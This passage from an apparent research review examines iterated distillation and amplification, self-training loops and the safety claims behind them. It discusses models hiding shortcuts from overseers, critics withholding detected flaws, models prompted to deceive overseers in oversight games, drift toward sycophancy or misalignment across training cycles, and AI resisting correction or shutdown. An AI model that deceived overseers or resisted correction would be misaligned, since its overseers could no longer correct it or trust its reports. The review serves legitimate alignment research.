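Wu, Li and Liu found that answers became less varied with all three training methods, whether they measured variety by wording, meaning or the equations used. This is compatible with Song and colleagues' finding that an answer key prevents the decline, because they measured the chance of solving a problem in many attempts. A model can use fewer different equations without becoming less likely to solve the problem.

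Wu, Li and Liu also tested the GSM8K-trained models on algebra questions from the harder MATH benchmark. Models trained to imitate right answers, or trained by alternating imitation with DPO, did worse on these questions over time. DPO alone raised the overall score, but mainly on the easiest questions, and the difference in scores between the easiest and hardest levels grew.

Easy questions can make up too much of the training data even when every label is right. If a model answers one question correctly nine times in ten and another once in ten, ten attempts at each produce about nine correct examples of the first and one of the second. Training on these makes the imbalance worse. *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (2025) found this pattern in models that answer questions about images. Over repeated rounds, hard questions made up a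 shrinking share of the data. The models' own answers were also much shorter than the original ones and sometimes skipped the reasoning.

*Better, Faster* (2026) tested a remedy over five rounds with Qwen2.5-1.5B on medical exam questions. Accuracy rose and then fell with STaR and ReST-EM. A method that collected more of the difficult examples improved the model in every round, though by less each time. Balancing the data therefore seems to postpone the limit without removing it.

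Accuracy and variety don't always fall together. In *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026), a model learns where in its own network to store new information. In the version that chose among layers, accuracy rose from 34.3% in round 2 to 39.1% in round 4, while the number of distinct choices per hundred fell from 85 to 33. In the version that chose among smaller modules, accuracy fell from 36.6% to 27.6% as distinct choices fell from 95 to 7. The main experiments stop at round 2 for this reason, so their results don't show that the two versions later diverge.

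The choice of which runs to report can also make a loop look better than it is. In *Self-WSP* (2026), language models repeatedly edited their own weights for up to 12 rounds. The models from the best three of 12 runs kept improving, but across all 12 eight-round runs on MATH, the edits that the models kept left validation accuracy unchanged on average.

Loops with an external check have done better, but their gains are still limited. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) reports an experiment on recovering a hidden rule, in which accuracy stayed nearly flat when the model trained itself without outside checks. Independent checks brought final accuracy to 99%, about 45 points higher. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) used a program to verify a model's answers for two rounds. The ceiling on what the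 model could solve rose in both rounds, but the second gain was smaller on the easier set of problems.

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports the same pattern across the field, with stronger improvement where the check is more reliable, but describes it as an observation rather than a measured law. It cites an experiment in which models from three companies criticized their own answers for ten rounds without training. The amount of new information per round fell by 55%, but a single verification step in the third round made it rise again.

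A loop can also keep producing gains if it moves on to new and harder questions, as Lee and colleagues' multiplication models did over some thirty rounds. The voting example and most of the stalled experiments return to the same questions or the same kind of questions. For the gains to continue, amplification has to work at every new level, and errors carry over from each level to the next, as in Shin and colleagues' grid task.

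Developers could also monitor the loop and stop it before it deteriorates. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) proposes scoring each round's data by how much it adds beyond the previous round, then using the score to weight examples and decide when to stop. Training beyond that point behaves like plain self-distillation. According to the paper, researchers still lack a unified explanation of why these loops deteriorate.

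### Deep Cogito's open models

Deep Cogito says it trained its open models by iterated distillation and amplification. It compares the amplification step to chain of thought, answer verification and sampling several responses. It doesn't mention an overseer who splits questions, so its amplification looks closer to the voting and filtering experiments than to the 2018 work.

The company started from Llama and Qwen models and says a small team developed its first release in about 75 days. It applied the method to all kinds of tasks, including those without checkable answers. It kept chains of reasoning short, partly because short chains are easier to distill in the next step. The announcement does not state how many rounds were run, where the questions came from, or how the company decided which answers were better. Without knowing how answers were judged, outsiders cannot tell whether the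 targets came from an external check.

The benchmark results in the announcement compare the finished models with other companies' models. The 70-billion-parameter version, for instance, outperformed Llama 3.3 70B. These comparisons can't separate the effect of the loop from the effect of better data or more training, and they don't show whether a second round improved on the first. To show that, the company would have to report two scores after each round, one for direct answers and one for amplified answers. The difference between them would measure the gain from amplification, and the next model's direct score would show how much of that gain distillation had kept.

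Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) introduces four models with 70 to 671 billion parameters. For the three smaller ones, the company mainly aimed to improve direct answers by training on the results of reasoning. The company says in a footnote that ordinary distillation without the chains of thought is not useful, which fits Yu and colleagues' failure to distill GSM8K reasoning into direct answers. It says it used a different approach but does not describe it.

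During training, the largest model also received feedback on its reasoning, as well as on its final answer. The company reports that this model matched the May 2025 version of DeepSeek R1 with chains of reasoning 60% shorter, which it attributes to better "intuition" about where to search. But the feedback also discouraged the model from wandering on its way to an answer, so it may have shortened the chains directly. The shorter chains therefore don't show that one round's improvement made the next round's amplification stronger. The company says all eight models up to that point cost less than $3.5 million in total, including data and more than a thousand training experiments.

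Deep Cogito's *Introducing Cogito v2.1* (November 2025) credits "process supervision" of the reasoning and does not mention iterated distillation and amplification. It also says that the company built both v2.1 and the earlier v2 from a DeepSeek base model. Because v2.1 may not have started from v2, the version numbers can't be used to count rounds. The European Open Source AI Index's *Cogito* entry identifies the base as DeepSeek-V3-Base and lists no sources for the data used in later training.

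Outside tests cover only the finished model. LLMBase's *Cogito v2.1 (Reasoning) vs Qwen3 Next 80B A3B (Reasoning)* compares it with an Alibaba model that is about an eighth its size and was released two months earlier.

| Test | Cogito v2.1, 671B (%) | Qwen3 Next, 80B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 76.8 | 75.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, broad knowledge | 84.9 | 82.4 |
| HLE, very hard exam questions | 11.0 | 11.7 |
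| LiveCodeBench, programming | 68.8 | 78.4 |
| Mathematics index | 72.7 | 84.3 |

Design for Online's *Deep Cogito* page gives the same programming score and credits its data to the testing firm Artificial Analysis and to Hugging Face. Cogito was about level with the smaller model on knowledge and science, and roughly ten points behind in programming and mathematics. But it used fewer tokens than Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaging 4,894 per question compared with 9,178, according to a chart from the company reproduced in The Decoder's *The "best open-weight LLM from a US company" is a finetuned Deepseek*. A fairer test of the loop would train two copies of the same DeepSeek base model with the same data and computing budget, one in a single round and the other in several.

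## Safety claims the experiments have not tested

The published tests of Deep Cogito's models measure accuracy and token use. Most experiments on iterated amplification and similar loops also measure accuracy or the quality of ordinary answers. But Christiano hopes the method will keep the trained model aligned with its overseer, meaning that the model keeps trying to do what the overseer wants, even once it is more capable than any person.

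According to Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, the safety case requires that distillation and amplification both preserve alignment, and that at least some people can keep extending their abilities by delegating to models. Cotra thinks these conditions are necessary but probably not sufficient. The safety case also needs an overseer who can judge the model's work, and a model that keeps its goal on unfamiliar inputs and continues to accept correction.

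### The overseer's values survive every distillation

Cotra's argument works by induction. If the first model acts as the overseer would, then a group made up of the overseer and several copies of that model should act as the overseer wants, because each copy does. If the next model faithfully imitates that group, it is also aligned, and the argument repeats for every later round. Christiano has made a similar argument and acknowledged that he had not formalized its steps.

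The inductive argument relies on "narrow" training methods such as imitation, which keep a model close to behavior the overseer already understands. Rewarding a model for long-term results can produce better strategies, but also strategies that exploit flaws in the reward. Cotra expects narrow methods to reduce this risk but not remove it.

The amplification step could fail even if every copy is aligned. One copy might look for the cheapest site for a bus depot, while another lists the districts whose residents rarely object to building work. An overseer who combines the two answers could put a noisy depot next to the people least able to complain, though neither copy proposed this. Voting among copies gives little protection, because copies of one model share whatever values they learned in the last distillation step.

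Researchers could test the claim by choosing a value that the overseer applies and, in every round, scoring both the amplified answers and the new model's direct answers on it. Comparing the scores would show whether amplification or training the new model had changed the value. The test questions would have to differ from the training questions, and the scoring method would have to stay the same throughout.

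The nearest evidence comes from Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, who repeatedly trained models on their predecessors' outputs. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. They gave each starting model one of seven traits:

- a mystical, effusive tone that they call "bliss"
- superstitious optimism
- hopelessness
- sycophancy
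- cynicism about human nature
- pessimism about Nvidia's shares
- general misalignment, such as advising someone to put a whole bonus into one start-up

In the basic version, the researchers trained a model on a small set of examples of the trait. This model then answered open-ended requests for advice, and they trained a fresh copy of the original model on its answers. They repeated the last two steps for several cycles. GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly each model showed the trait, from 1 to 100, using twelve questions per trait. If s(Mⱼ) is the score after cycle j, a run counted as growth when

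max over j ≥ 4 of [s(Mⱼ) − s(M_seed)] ≥ 15,

where M_seed is the model trained on the original examples.

| Training method | Each cycle starts from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating chat answers | The original model | Traits mostly persisted or decayed |
| Imitating free-form documents | The original model | Traits grew in 12 of 270 trials |
| Preference training (DPO) | The previous cycle's model | Traits grew in many settings, sometimes to an extreme |
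| Preference training (DPO) | The original model | Traits mostly persisted or decayed |

Traits rarely grew under imitation, and small changes could stop the growth. Superstitious optimism grew when the researchers used 24 starting examples and 30 or 40 new answers per cycle, but with 26 starting examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. The researchers reran several cases of growth ten times with new random seeds but the same M_seed. Superstitious optimism grew in none of the reruns, and sycophancy grew in five. When they retrained M_seed as well, no rerun reproduced the growth. Larger datasets made traits more stable, and in some runs bliss lasted for at least 20 cycles without growing.

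Preference training taught the model to favor its predecessor's answers over the original model's. When the weights carried over between cycles, each cycle pushed the model further in the same direction. A fixed bias in a self-rewarding model's judgements would build up in the same way. Restarting each cycle from the original model almost always kept scores from rising. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and its scores stopped rising after the second cycle.

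When a trait grew stronger, the writing usually got worse. One model scored nearly the maximum for superstitious optimism with answers that were mostly lucky emojis. Continual preference training did less harm to coherence, though sentences became much shorter by the fourth cycle. Roe and colleagues consider this the most worrying setting, because a model can become more biased while still appearing to work normally. They recommend that developers who repeatedly update a model on user feedback watch for traits that people tend to reward, such as sycophancy.

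These results are mostly reassuring about the risk of a harmful trait growing from cycle to cycle. They are less so about values that developers want to keep, because losing those would also be a failure. The 15-point threshold is also better suited to detecting sudden growth than slow loss. A value that lost two points per cycle would be down 14 points after seven cycles, still within the threshold, but down 40 after twenty.

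Each model in the study answered alone, with no overseer and no amplification. The preference training simulated users who always favour the newest model, whereas a real overseer might object once a trait became extreme. The 2018 experiments trained X by imitation without restarting it, so they differ from both the imitation runs in the table and the preference runs. The datasets were also small, and the requests were single questions rather than long conversations.

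### Traits that pass through unrelated data

An overseer who reads every training answer might still miss a change in values. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that has nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment as follows:

1. A prompt tells a teacher model that it loves, for example, cats.
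2. The teacher continues thousands of sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. A program removes any output that contains something other than correctly formatted numbers.
4. The researchers train a student on 10,000 of the remaining examples, without the prompt about cats.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

After training, the student sometimes names cats far more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for some animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Later work that Nief and colleagues cite traced the effect to tokens in the data where the teacher and student would have made different predictions. Excluding those tokens from training removed the effect.

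The open-model experiments used LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning. It leaves a weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds a correction made from two much smaller matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

The rank r limits how complex the correction can be, and α controls its size. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was usually strongest at a middle rank and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, while a preference for dolphins never transferred.

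The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. The table shows how often students trained at rank 32 mentioned wolves, compared with a baseline of 8.9%.

| System prompt during training | Tested with Qwen prompt (%) | Tested with no prompt (%) | Tested with ChatGPT prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |
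| None | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |

The researchers removed most of the effect by switching off the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, and restored most of it by switching the correction on only at that word. The student had tied the preference to text that was present throughout its training.

The dependence on LoRA makes subliminal learning an unreliable way for traits to spread, at least in open models. It doesn't explain the results with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service fine-tunes them. The experiments also cover only one transfer, from a teacher that wrote everything itself, whereas in iterated amplification the overseer writes the final answer. A human overseer's wording might break a hidden signal, but in practice a model such as H′ would write most of the answers and could add its own signals. A test of value preservation would therefore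 need questions unrelated to the training task, asked both with and without the system prompt used in training.

### An amplified overseer can judge the model it trains

In Christiano's plan, copies of the current model are meant to help the overseer stay more capable than the model in training. Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains why greater ability may not be enough. Suppose a weak agent A produces an output, and a stronger overseer B rewards A based on B's estimate of the output's value to B. This encourages A's best work only if B can estimate that value at least as well as A can. B may be more capable overall but lack a fact that A has. For instance, a teacher may write far better essays than a student but fail to notice that the student copied one from an obscure book.

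Researchers could train a model on a task with a tempting shortcut that they know about and the overseer doesn't. They would measure how often the amplified overseer finds the shortcut, and whether correction stops the model from using it or only teaches the model to hide it. They would need to repeat this over several rounds, because each round improves both the overseer's helpers and the model they oversee. Saunders and colleagues' experiments with summaries made part of the first measurement and showed that a model could detect flaws without mentioning them in its critiques.

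*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimates how strong a model a chain of overseers could oversee. In nested scalable oversight, as the paper calls it, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next. The chain fails if any step fails. The estimates come from games between an overseer and a model that tries to get past it. The paper measures each model's playing strength on the Elo scale and relates it to that model's general ability, as measured by its Chatbot Arena rating.

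With a gap of 400 Elo points between the first overseer and the final model, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in the bluffing game Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. A judge who guesses in Debate is right half the time, so that figure is less impressive than it looks. Success rates fell further at larger gaps.

Splitting the gap into smaller steps helps only if the game favours the overseer. In a simple case, each extra point of general ability adds one point of playing strength on both sides. Let Δ be the total gap in ability, n the number of steps, and A the overseer's advantage over an equally capable opponent. The model in the paper then gives a success probability of

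P(n) = [1 + 10^((Δ/n − A)/400)]⁻ⁿ.

If the gap is 800 points and the overseer has an advantage of 600 points, a single step succeeds 24% of the time. Dividing the gap into four equal steps raises the chance that they all succeed to 68%, but with eight steps it falls to 65% because there are more chances to fail. If the overseer has no advantage, a single step succeeds 1% of the time, and four steps all succeed 0.3% of the time.

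In Backdoor Code, stronger models became much better at getting past the overseer, while stronger overseers barely improved. In Debate, extra ability helped the overseers but hardly helped their opponents. Developers could therefore look for forms of oversight in which extra ability helps the overseer more than its opponent. This would matter especially in iterated amplification, where every round makes both sides more capable.

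The researchers ran games only for single steps and calculated the results for whole chains. They assumed that the steps don't affect one another, although a mistake in one step could make a mistake in the next more likely. They also prompted models to be deceptive instead of training them to be, and winning a game did not change the losing model's values. The estimates may be too pessimistic for iterated amplification in one respect, because its overseer has help from several copies of a model, while each overseer in the games was a single model. An experiment on amplified oversight would have to measure how much the copies add.

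### The model keeps its goal on unfamiliar inputs

Hubinger evaluates proposals for safe AI separately on outer alignment, which is whether the training target expresses what people want, and inner alignment, which is whether the trained model pursues that target. Better decompositions can improve the target without ensuring that the model learns to pursue it. Christiano and colleagues hope that X will learn the overseer's goal while learning to act competently. They contrast this with the usual approach of writing down a reward and then training a capable model to maximize it.

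Suppose an overseer prefers transit plans that serve the most people, and in every training city most people live near the centre. A model that always favours the centre would match all the overseer's answers. The difference would show only in a city where most people live in the suburbs. Researchers could train a model on the first kind of city and test it on the second, comparing its plans with those of the amplified overseer. They would also have to distinguish lost competence from a changed goal. Impossible timetables would show that the model had lost competence, while an excellent plan that favoured the centre would show that its goal had changed.

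Yang, Li and colleagues' network and Snell and colleagues' model both relied on patterns that held only in training. These failures lowered accuracy on questions with one right answer, so they don't show what a model would do if it stayed competent but two goals that agreed in training required different actions. The wolf experiment involved a preference, which largely disappeared when the system prompt changed. If a desirable value depended on the prompt in the same way, developers who tested only with the training prompt would not notice the dependence.

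One reply to this worry is that a model with a different goal must either do worse in training or behave unacceptably on some possible input. Developers could then look for such inputs and train the model on them, or examine its internal workings. But they would have to find the input and recognize what was wrong with the answer, which is hardest on the tasks that motivate iterated amplification. The 2018 experiments tested the trained model, X, on new puzzles generated the same way as the training puzzles, so they had little chance of revealing a different goal.

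### Willingness to accept correction lasts

Christiano thinks corrigibility matters more than an exact match between the model's values and the overseer's, which he considers unnecessary. A corrigible AI leaves people in control and helps them find and fix its mistakes. A model with a slightly wrong idea of the overseer's preferences could still predict that the overseer wants to correct it. It would then help with the correction and prefer successors that follow the overseer's actual preferences over ones that copy its own mistaken version. Christiano compares this to a basin of attraction, in which a system that starts close enough to the right behavior moves closer over time. He sees this as protection against values drifting during amplification.

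Eliezer Yudkowsky has raised the opposite possibility, that an AI might seem corrigible while it is weak and behave in unforeseen ways once it becomes more intelligent. Christiano replies that corrigibility would shape how the model reasons at every step, rather than being a principle it might reinterpret later. Argument alone cannot settle this disagreement, partly because nobody has a good measure of corrigibility. Observing that a model accepted a correction does not show why it did.

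The basin does make a prediction that researchers could test. They could plant a small flaw in the model's idea of the overseer's preferences, let the model help to train its successor, and measure the flaw after each round. If dₙ is the size of the flaw after n rounds, the simplest version of the prediction is

dₙ₊₁ = λdₙ, with λ < 1.

If each round multiplies a flaw by λ, a flaw of 20 points would shrink to about 8 after four rounds with λ = 0.8 and grow to about 41 with λ = 1.2. Researchers would also need tests in which the overseer tries to stop or change the model during a task, since a model could do what the overseer prefers in ordinary cases and still resist being stopped.

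Many of the planted traits weakened in Roe and colleagues' imitation runs. But each cycle trained a fresh copy of the original model, which had never had the trait, so imperfect copying is enough to explain the decline. Imperfect copying could have weakened a desirable trait in the same way. No model had information about what an overseer wanted or helped correct anything.

Sycophancy is also easy to confuse with corrigibility. A corrigible model would let its overseer retrain it even if it thought the overseer was wrong, but it would also say that it disagreed. The models that Africa and Mani trained on self-scored answers became more likely to confirm users' false claims. A test that counted every agreement with the user as willingness to accept correction would have recorded this change as greater corrigibility.

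Max Harms argues that corrigibility should be an AI's only goal, because other goals could give it reasons to resist being shut down. His proposal is stricter than Christiano's. Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, reports that essentially no experiments have followed from Harms's proposal, with no benchmarks, training runs or papers that test it. Other researchers have studied related behavior, such as whether a model allows people to shut it down, but testing a finished model once would not show whether it would keep allowing this through repeated rounds of amplification.

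### People can decompose tasks beyond their own ability

Cotra's third condition is that there is some level of general ability above which a person could eventually solve any problem that any intelligent system could solve, given unlimited time and memory and helpers of similar ability. It also requires that at least some human experts are above this level. The condition matters for safety as well as capability because, if people can't split a task usefully, the developers will need another source of training targets, and the overseer's judgement will no longer define what the model learns.

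Christiano and colleagues need only the weaker assumption that a person can coordinate copies of X well enough to beat one copy. Their evidence is that human organizations often outperform individuals. However, much of an organization's advantage comes from differences in what its members know, which copies of one model lack.

They also sketch how someone might compare two transit designs by asking which is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. They divide usefulness into questions about particular groups of riders, expected passenger numbers, speed and delays. They divide cost into construction, maintenance and effects on the city, with further questions about comparable projects and interest rates. They don't divide the question about risks, which may be the hardest to split because nobody can assign a subquestion about a danger that nobody has thought of.

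A convincing experiment would use problems that the participants can't solve alone, however long they have, but that a separate group of experts knows the answers to. Each participant would choose the subquestions, send them to separate copies of a model and combine the answers. As a baseline, the model would attempt the whole problem repeatedly, using the same number of calls, and a vote would decide the answer. Any gain over this baseline would then come from the decomposition. Researchers could raise the limit on calls from ten to a hundred and then a thousand to see whether the results kept improving.

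Existing experiments each cover part of this. Cotra mentions Ought as gathering evidence on the second and third conditions. Ought later refined decompositions for reading medical papers, but its developers had the correct answers to guide them and could read the papers themselves. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, written hints about how to divide long problems helped GPT-5.2, but those problems were built from smaller connected ones, so a good way to divide them was guaranteed to exist, which isn't the case for a transit system.

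Even the proposed experiment couldn't fully confirm Cotra's condition, because no finite test can show that people's abilities grow without limit. It could provide evidence against the condition if skilled participants stopped improving after a hundred calls while the experts' answers were still far better. More copies of the same model would then be unlikely to close the gap.
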